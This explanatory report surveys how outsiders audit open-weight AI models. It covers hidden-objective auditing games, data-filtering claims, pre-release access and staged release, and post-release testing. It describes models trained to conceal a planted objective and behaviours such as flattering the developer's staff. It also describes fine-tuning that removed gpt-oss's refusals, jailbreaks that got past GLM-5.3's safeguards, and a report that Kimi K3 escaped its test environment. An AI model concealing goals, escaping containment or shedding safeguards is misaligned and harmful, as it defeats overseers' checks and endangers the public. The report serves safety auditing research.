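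According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while a fourth could only query the model online. The first three teams all found the objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

The successful teams searched the training data, used prompts that got round the concealment, and examined the model with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into simpler patterns, called features, that people can often label. One prompting method had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned not to reveal the hidden information when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed it when writing as the user.

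The fourth team had an especially hard task because the biases were fictional. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that outside reviewers cannot recognise such behaviour from the model's answers alone. They may notice that a recipe oddly includes chocolate, but no real study would lead them to connect this with reward models, as the training data did.

The experiment had only four teams, and each successful team had both the weights and the data. It therefore shows that deeper access can help a great deal, but not whether the weights, the data or both made the difference. This matters for open-weight models, whose auditors normally get the weights without the data.

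### Did data or internal access make the difference?

Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times. In the first of these studies, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals. A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it in 42%. Data search and internal tools were both important to success.

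However, the internal tools depended on the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken's agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on other text. They suspected that the first had worked partly as a complicated way to search the incriminating documents. An outside auditor without those documents could not have built that autoencoder.

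In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a tool that does not need the hidden documents. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers trained the pair on generic text to make the rebuilt activation match the original, which rewards descriptions that preserve a lot of information. They then gave the tool to an agent investigating a model with the same hidden objective.

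Agents could identify the objective with only this tool and ordinary conversation. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text did not reliably help.

Data search alone also worked well when the agents had only the data from the first training stage, which included the invented documents. Many searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately, and the new tool did not improve their results. Agents with data from every stage did worse because they assumed the problem came from later stages and mostly searched the data from those stages.

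These results are good news for auditors of open models, but they come from tests on only one planted objective. Anthropic has published the code and trained versions of the tool for several popular open models. The researchers applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant signal, and versions trained on a later layer did not produce the telltale terms. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use. The tool's descriptions also sometimes contain false details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model might be unable to put a planted trigger into words. Training the tool for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators.

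In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and published both the model and its training data. The original model had revealed its secret in 1.2% of attempts when prompted to speak as a user, and in 11.4% when prompted to complete a description of its own odd behaviour. Neither method worked on the replica. A sparse autoencoder trained on unrelated conversations contained a feature that became active when the replica exploited a bias, but the team could not say whether auditors would have understood what the feature meant.

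The replication also shows how valuable an earlier checkpoint can be. Before the last training stage, which taught the model to hide its objective, automated questioning often got the model to reveal it. After that stage, the model almost never revealed it, even when the questioner already knew the objective. An auditor with the checkpoint from before the last stage could probably have found the objective just by asking.

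Internal access gave less of an advantage in a broader test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent never had access to the training data, so the test compared internal tools with prompting.

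With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. None of the tools that read or changed activations did as well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly reduced it on models trained more strongly not to confess.

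In one case, the most useful prompts recovered traces of the missing training data. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent made it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users did in its training examples. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. This method requires control over the exact format of the prompt, which anyone running an open model has but many commercial chatbots do not allow.

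A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. AuditBench models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Some test models may also be poor targets. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models both showed their supposed behaviour more than half the time when prompted to and did so clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B.

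### Checking a claim about training data

A developer can try to make an open model safer by removing dangerous material from its data before training. Several leading companies say they do this, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or how well this worked. By contrast, the researchers published their own models, data and filtering code.

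A two-stage filter removed training documents to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. First, a program searched the data for terms that Llama 3.3 70B had compiled from 24,453 relevant scientific documents. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training data. A small language model then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

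O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They trained one on unfiltered data and another on data from a stricter filter, which skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

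The team then tried to teach the filtered models about the unwanted topics by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas safeguards added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 accelerators, so a determined group could run a longer one. When the team both fine-tuned the models and gave them a passage that contained the answer, every defence failed.

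Outsiders can check some parts of this claim with nothing but the filtered model. Other parts require the data or a comparison model.

| Part of the claim | What an auditor can learn from the weights | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows little about the dangerous topics | A direct answer, as good as the test questions | Good questions, preferably private |
| The knowledge is hard to restore | Whether it resists the attacks the auditor tries | Computing power and relevant text |
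| Filtering did not reduce general ability | The model's current ability | A similar model trained on unfiltered data |
| Filtering caused the lack of knowledge | Indirect evidence from its resistance to fine-tuning | The data, the training code and an unfiltered model |
| The filter removed the right documents | Very little | The data before and after filtering |

A model's resistance to fine-tuning is useful indirect evidence of how well its training data was filtered. If dangerous knowledge returns after a few dozen steps, a developer's claim of thorough filtering looks doubtful. If it doesn't, the filtering may have worked, or the model may have seen little biology for some other reason. Auditors would need the data to check whether the filter had, for example, missed documents in other languages or removed harmless medical research.

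The test questions can also mislead auditors. On the public biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. An auditor who skipped this step could credit a filtered model with knowledge it does not have.

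### Tracing a model's answers to its training data

Fully open models let outsiders check such claims. AI2's OLMoTrace tool searches the training data of its OLMo models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word, and shows the documents they came from. An auditor can use it to see whether the model copied a test answer or private text. A match does not prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, because the same words may occur in many places, and the tool does not detect paraphrases.

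EleutherAI's Pythia models are better suited to questions about timing, because EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each model and the order of its training data. Researchers can therefore compare a model before and after it was trained on a particular text. Newer releases continue this work. AI2 published data and checkpoints again with OLMo 3 in November 2025, and the Deep Ignorance models use the same architecture as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia.

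These models are small compared with the largest open-weight releases. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Anyone may download and modify it, but Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in its training data documentation. According to the passage he quotes, the data came from the open internet, public repositories and unnamed third parties, and some of it may be subject to intellectual property protection. An auditor could not tell from this passage whether Inkling was trained on a given test, website or medical record.

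Other open developers vary widely in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on 100 points of disclosure about their main model, from its data sources to its effects after release. In the latest edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. Meta scored 31, down from 60 the year before, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30. All 13 companies, open and closed, averaged about 41.

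Stanford HAI reports that IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give external parties such as auditors access to it. The three lower-scoring companies, which are among the most influential open developers, published their weights but were not open about much else.

The Index changed its criteria in 2025, so part of the fall in the average score from the previous year's 58 may reflect that change. The Index measures what companies disclose, not whether those disclosures are accurate. Its ratings of open models cover versions from 2025, including Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A low score for one of these models does not prove that the company's latest release is equally opaque.

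### Why developers withhold their data

Copyright gives developers a reason to withhold training data. A complete list of training texts could help authors and publishers show that a company had copied their work, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. The possibility of copying is also a reason for public concern about what the data contains. An auditor who only wants to check for test questions or dangerous biology does not need to publish a list of books, but the company might still worry that a court could demand the auditor's notes.

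The privacy argument against publication is stronger because the people in the data have done nothing to deserve exposure. Removing names is not always enough, since other details can identify someone. But withholding the dataset does not fully protect people once the weights are public. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can extract training data from a model even when they can only query it online. People in the data may therefore benefit from an auditor who can find their records before the release.

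Competition also gives companies a reason to withhold information. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that companies are disclosing less about their data and designs as more of them compete. Developers of closed models fear that outsiders will use access to copy the model, but a company that publishes its weights has already accepted that risk. How it chooses and prepares its data may be one of its few remaining advantages, so it could guard that information more closely than a closed developer would.

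IBM's score suggests that disclosure is compatible with running a business, at least for some companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosure about data, computing power and other inputs. Business customers may ask harder questions about where a model came from because they could share the legal risk. IBM also has many sources of income besides its models, so a start-up with one product might have more to lose from the same openness.

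Hazardous content is the best reason to keep some data out of public view. If a developer published everything that a biology filter had removed, readers would have a ready-made collection of the most worrying texts. But such content makes up only a small part of a typical dataset, and a developer can still publish the filter's rules, count what it removed or let vetted auditors inspect a sample. Technical methods can also let auditors search data without receiving a copy. As a compromise, the creators of the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used share its accompanying scientific documents only with people who register for access.

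## How do auditors get access before the weights are published?

Before an open model is released, only its developer has the weights, so auditors who want to influence the release must work on the developer's terms. A complete audit programme starts with a contract and ends with the developer's decision whether to publish. In between, the auditors need a version of the model, permission to modify it, background information and enough time.

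### From contract to release decision

A contract sets what the auditors will test, what they may see and what they may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Anything they produce with an unreleased model or model version counts as OpenAI's confidential information. One excerpt exempts research results from a version on general release.

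That exemption is more useful with an open model than with a closed one, because a tester can repeat an experiment on the public weights. But results from an earlier, unpublished checkpoint can stay confidential, so an auditor who found a serious fault in one might be unable to tell anyone about it.

The agreed scope of an audit can be narrow. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss but was not asked whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Its recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and either improve the tests or add new ones, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days.

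Next, the developer supplies a checkpoint, often from late in training because the final version does not exist yet. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI ran its own tests of gpt-oss on a near-final checkpoint. They say its capabilities were similar to those of the released model, but the scores are not exactly comparable. After release, auditors can check such claims by running the same tests on the published files.

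Testers who study dangerous capabilities also need a helpful-only variant, a version of the model trained to comply even with harmful requests. If a model refuses to answer a question about a virus, the tester can't tell whether it could have given the answer. OpenAI lets testers in biology and cybersecurity use models both with and without safeguards. Although the public never gets the helpful-only variant of a closed model, the variant of an open model previews what downstream users will soon be able to make themselves.

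A helpful-only variant lets auditors test what the model can already do, but an attacker might also train it to do more. Testing for this requires fine-tuning the model. The developer can give auditors a copy of the weights, or let them submit training data through an online service while the weights stay on its own computers. It can also do the fine-tuning itself and share the modified model or just the results. Cost affects this choice as much as secrecy does, because these tests are expensive.

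Auditors can plan better tests if they see the developer's internal results. For example, if the developer has tried only one kind of fine-tuning, the auditors can try another. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders who see the results and methods may notice blind spots or poorly chosen danger thresholds.

Testing time ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed Anthropic model. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and rerun those that give surprising results, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. But longer testing takes more of the developer's staff time and can delay the release. Short deadlines are a bigger problem for audits of open models, since fine-tuning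 experiments usually take longer than prompting.

The auditors then report to the developer, which may change its own tests or the model before deciding whether to release it. For gpt-oss, the recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. A public report may come much later. METR published its account in October 2025, more than two months after the weights came out, and OpenAI reviewed it first. METR did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper.

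### How much access does an open-weight release call for?

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each combining access to the model with information about it. They link the levels to different readings of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
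| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The information given to auditors can cover training data, safeguards, internal test results and how the developer plans to deploy the model. Charnock and colleagues rightly treat time as a separate part of access, because an auditor with the weights and full documentation but only three days to work may learn less than one who has a month with a helpful-only variant.

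A powerful open-weight model should be audited at AL3. Everyone will have white-box access on the day of release, so auditors with anything less would be testing a more restricted model than the public will get. Publication is also irreversible, so the decision to publish should clearly depend on the audit's results. Tse and colleagues likewise say that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and internal states, and that worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before release.

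AL3 also calls for comprehensive information, which open-weight developers may be less willing to give. If a developer shares only the weights before release, auditors just get earlier access to something they would soon have anyway.

Charnock and colleagues list several dangers of deeper access, including theft of the weights, reverse engineering of the design and misuse by a malicious evaluator. The first two matter much less to a company that is about to publish the weights, although a leak during testing could still make them public before the company has made its final decision. A modified version made for testing can also be more dangerous than the original. Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI did not publish the weights of its maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss and described the method only in general terms.

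Giving auditors full access to every small model would waste scarce expertise. Tse and colleagues scale the effort by comparing each release with the best closed models. Releases that exceed them warrant the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit, those at the same level need standardised tests, and those well below need only lighter checks. Taken literally, this rule would exempt most open models from a third-party audit, since they usually trail the best closed models. But an open model that trails them can still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download and modify, so it seems better to compare releases with the best existing open model.

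### gpt-oss: outsiders review the method

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of several million dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at tasks.

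In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without loss of general ability. In other experiments, they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols into which another model, o3, had inserted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, it practised on hacking challenges in a simulated environment.

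The researchers compared the results mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit biological knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

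SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models but would not significantly advance them. They had not fine-tuned the competing models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get from those models.

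A result below o3 is only modestly reassuring, because o3 was already strong in biology. OpenAI had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in that field. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also stresses that gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

The experiments also tested one of OpenAI's precautions, which was to filter hazardous material from the training data and roughly halve the share of several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction in biology data. An auditor who knew only that OpenAI had cut the data might have overestimated how much the precaution helped.

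OpenAI asked outside experts to review these experiments rather than repeat them because, it argued, few organisations outside the large AI companies had the necessary infrastructure and skills. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The process took several weeks.

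METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the results on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in protocols, more thoroughly | Corrected problems that had inflated scores and retested all the models |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with deliberate errors |
| Show how results change with more computing power at test time | Published this for one evaluation |
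| Specify the assumed attacker's computing power, expertise and data | Set them out in the paper |
| Separate refusals from a lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for High capability | Said that it had internal thresholds in biology and chemistry but did not share them |

ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss had beaten the experts on that test too, OpenAI would have had more reason to treat the model as High capability. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent items and partly addressed the other.

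OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counts eight in its table, probably because it treats the one about criteria as only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on getting the model to perform at its best, but only two of the six on additional evaluations. It did not adopt METR's one suggestion for a safeguard, which METR had marked as low priority.

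The review improved the experiments, and OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. But METR checked the method and evidence without running the modified model itself, so it could judge whether the test was well designed but had to trust OpenAI's account of what happened. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also excluded some plausible routes to harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

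### Inkling: outsiders test the model

Thinking Machines Lab gave outsiders access to the Inkling model before publishing its weights in July 2026. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* names four organisations and describes what each one tested. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

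According to the developer's summary, none of the testers found capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models. Where safeguards were relevant, the testers did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than its competitors'. The company does not say how long the testers had, whether they could fine-tune the model or what internal information they saw, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly FAR.AI, for example, was able to test the model.

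Thinking Machines carried out the fine-tuning study itself, training variants of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and then repeating the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. The variants remained comparable to existing open models. As the company describes it, this study was narrower than that of OpenAI, which also trained gpt-oss to be better at dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines' study shows more about what happens if someone removes Inkling's refusals than about what someone could do with specialist data and a large budget.

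The company concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, but when every developer uses it, each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to periodically check the cumulative trend in risk as well as the increase from the latest model.

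### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay for a hacking model

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and was improved only through further training, during which its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit real vulnerabilities, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

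This supports Tse and colleagues' advice to repeat tests after each major change. A developer who relied on tests of GLM-5.2 because the base model was the same would have missed the increase.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI planned to use the delay to test and strengthen its safeguards, while only selected security partners had access. Baptista and Chen add in Reuters that the company would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. That restriction could apply only to Z.AI's own service, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

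ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of the outsiders who worked on trials of the model, including researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and DarkNavy. The trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Finding these flaws early gives the software's owners a chance to fix them and shows that the model is capable. But it does not establish how well the model's safeguards work or how much more dangerous fine-tuning could make the model.

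Z.AI published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the company's statement that it added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber capabilities. The model card lists detailed benchmark scores but no results from that evaluation. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This condition may influence large cloud companies, but criminals who download the model have no reason to obey it.

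The delay was still notable. A researcher at Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as the researcher knew, no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so it is not a neutral judge of the company, but the statement came first and is easy to check. A more serious concern is that Z.AI announced the approximate release date before it had finished the evaluation. The company may have been ready to postpone again, but it evidently expected the model to pass.

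### What the three cases have in common

| | gpt-oss | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' access | Draft paper, data description and transcripts; joint tests with SecureBio | Early access to the model for four organisations | Controlled access for selected security partners |
| Time | Several weeks | Not stated by the developer | About two weeks from announcement to release |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | By OpenAI, with outside review of the method | By Thinking Machines | None reported in the model card |
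| Main finding | Below o3 overall; small addition to open models' biological capabilities | No material risk beyond existing open models | Strong ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Effect on release | OpenAI improved its tests and published | Thinking Machines published | Z.AI waited two weeks and published |

In none of these cases does the developer report that outsiders fine-tuned the model independently, although that test best represents what the public can do after release. None of the outside work stopped a release either. That may be because the models were safe enough to publish, but three approvals are little evidence of how a developer would respond to unfavorable findings.

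Most developers appear to do less. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models for the research organisation RAND in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026). They argued that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models, and proposed four approaches that account for the distinct risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

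The review covered models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026, so it predates Inkling and GLM-5.3. It also counted every model family equally, although an omission matters much more for a frontier model than for a weak one. Still, such a low result makes it unlikely that tests suited to open weights had become routine by the spring of 2026.

### Staged release as a way to gain time

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and publishes the weights last, if at all. Until then, it can monitor use, fix faults and withdraw the model. Auditors can use this period to find problems while the developer can still act on them.

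Thinking Machines describes a possible series of stages:

- Selected defenders get to use the model online, so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
- Vetted defenders get to fine-tune it, for example to build tools that detect attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers get white-box access to study its safeguards and the limits of its capabilities.
- The public gets monitored access, which lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model.
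- Anyone can download the weights.

The company does not treat these steps as a fixed sequence, and a developer can stop before the end if the evidence is bad. White-box access for researchers is the most useful step for an audit because it is the closest to the access the public will eventually have. Public access through an online service provides evidence about real users, but the service's filters can hide what the model would do without them.

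Hosted fine-tuning is a useful option between ordinary online access and a copy of the weights. Thinking Machines' Tinker, for example, lets customers train a model on their own data while the company keeps the weights. This allows more misuse than ordinary online access, but the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. Auditors could use a similar service to run tampering evaluations without the hardware for a very large model. They would need an exemption from any rule against harmful training data, and confidence that the provider was not secretly limiting what they could do.

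Staged access also has drawbacks. Each stage gives more people a chance to misuse the model, and a slow programme can leave defenders preparing for a model that other models have already overtaken. Auditors can save some time by preparing their tests in advance on comparable closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that open-weight models trail the most advanced closed models by six months to a year, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. However, GLM-5.3 trailed by much less on some cyber tests, so auditors cannot count on having that long to prepare.

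The length of a stage should depend on the work to be done in it. Two weeks may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it is probably too short to investigate an unexpected result, fine-tune a very large model in several ways, and wait for the owners of hundreds of software projects to fix their code.

### The green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI connects staged release to a judgement about risk. It sorts models into three zones:

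| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model maliciously | Publish the weights with documentation and monitor their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, restrict access to certain users or purposes, or offer the model online while considering a weight release |
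| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a "red line", for example in biology or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

To place a model in a zone, a developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The framework has no formula for combining these factors, but a model crosses a threshold when the first three together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. The same capabilities could therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable another, depending on how good the defences are.

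Open models reach each threshold at a lower level of measured capability than closed ones. One reason is that a release reaches every kind of user, from people who run the model unchanged to teams with nearly the resources of its developer. A more skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which the least skilled users can then run. A test that measures only what novices can do with the original model would therefore underestimate the risk novices pose to the public.

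This is a better basis for a release decision than the refusal rate of the original model. The green zone requires a developer to consider the worst modified versions before publishing. But its entry does not mention an external audit, and the yellow zone lists auditors' access as only one of several options. A developer could therefore classify its own model as green and publish it without any outsider checking the classification.

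The framework is also of little use if a developer moves a model into the red zone after release, when Tse and colleagues can only recommend measures by the wider community of hosting sites, companies and defenders. A mistaken green rating is far worse than a mistaken yellow one, which might cause only a few weeks of delay, so auditors' time is best spent on models near the boundary between green and yellow.

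### Who decides when a model moves to the next stage?

An objection to staged release is that developers set the conditions they must meet to move to the next stage. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to publish it before competitors make it obsolete. If the company can choose the test, interpret the result and change the pass mark, the stages may do little more than delay a decision it has already made.

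Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights before it had a complete public standard for doing so. The company says it has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should stop the process or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish more detailed criteria, including conditions for stopping, as it learns from Inkling and later models.

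OpenAI has a written framework with defined risk levels, but METR ran into a similar problem. When METR asked how OpenAI decides that a model has High capability, the company described a holistic process based on test results, possible threats, safeguards and other evidence. After METR followed up, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

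Developers have some good reasons for flexibility. A test can turn out to be faulty, as ProtocolQA did, and a strict threshold on a faulty test could block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. New tests may also measure a danger better than those available when the developer wrote its rules. Thinking Machines adds that a model too risky to release today may become acceptable once defences improve.

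None of these reasons requires the developer to keep its thresholds secret from auditors. METR would prefer developers to publish defined thresholds and keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly but share them with the public or external reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. Reviewers who had the thresholds in advance could tell whether a model had passed and whether the developer had changed them after seeing the score.

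## Who tests open models after release, and how long do the findings hold?

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can choose what to test and publish the results without asking the developer. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, and within nine weeks a US government institute, a Japanese one, a security company and a rival developer had reported their own tests. But each test covers one version of a model and uses the methods available at the time, while other people keep modifying the model and improving the methods.

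### Testers who need no permission

Government institutes publish some of the most consistent results because they run the same tests on one model after another. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reports that it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, without using Z.AI's online service. It also reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, since a configuration error can make a model look weaker than it is.

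Universities build many of the tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which several evaluators now use to measure hacking ability, and CAISI built another test from challenges on an Arizona State University platform. Non-profits sometimes demonstrate a single danger instead of building a test. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) recounts how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that its instructions would have worked.

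Companies also test models they did not make. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, and has an interest in this comparison, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

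Businesses considering an open model need to know whether it will behave well in a particular job. The security company Irregular advises them to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. Government buyers can do the same, and NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations when US agencies buy AI systems.

Testers who work without the developer must contain the model themselves, and they need good security if they give a capable model hacking tools. According to MacCarthy, cybersecurity researchers found that the open model Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

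### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) and CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. Their findings could warn defenders, but Moonshot had little time to improve the model in the four days before the planned date, and the assessment mentions no agreement to wait for the results.

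The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability is less certain than their estimates for other models because it relied on ExploitBench alone, while the others drew on more tests.

ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run any code the attacker wants. Its score is the percentage of available milestones it reaches.

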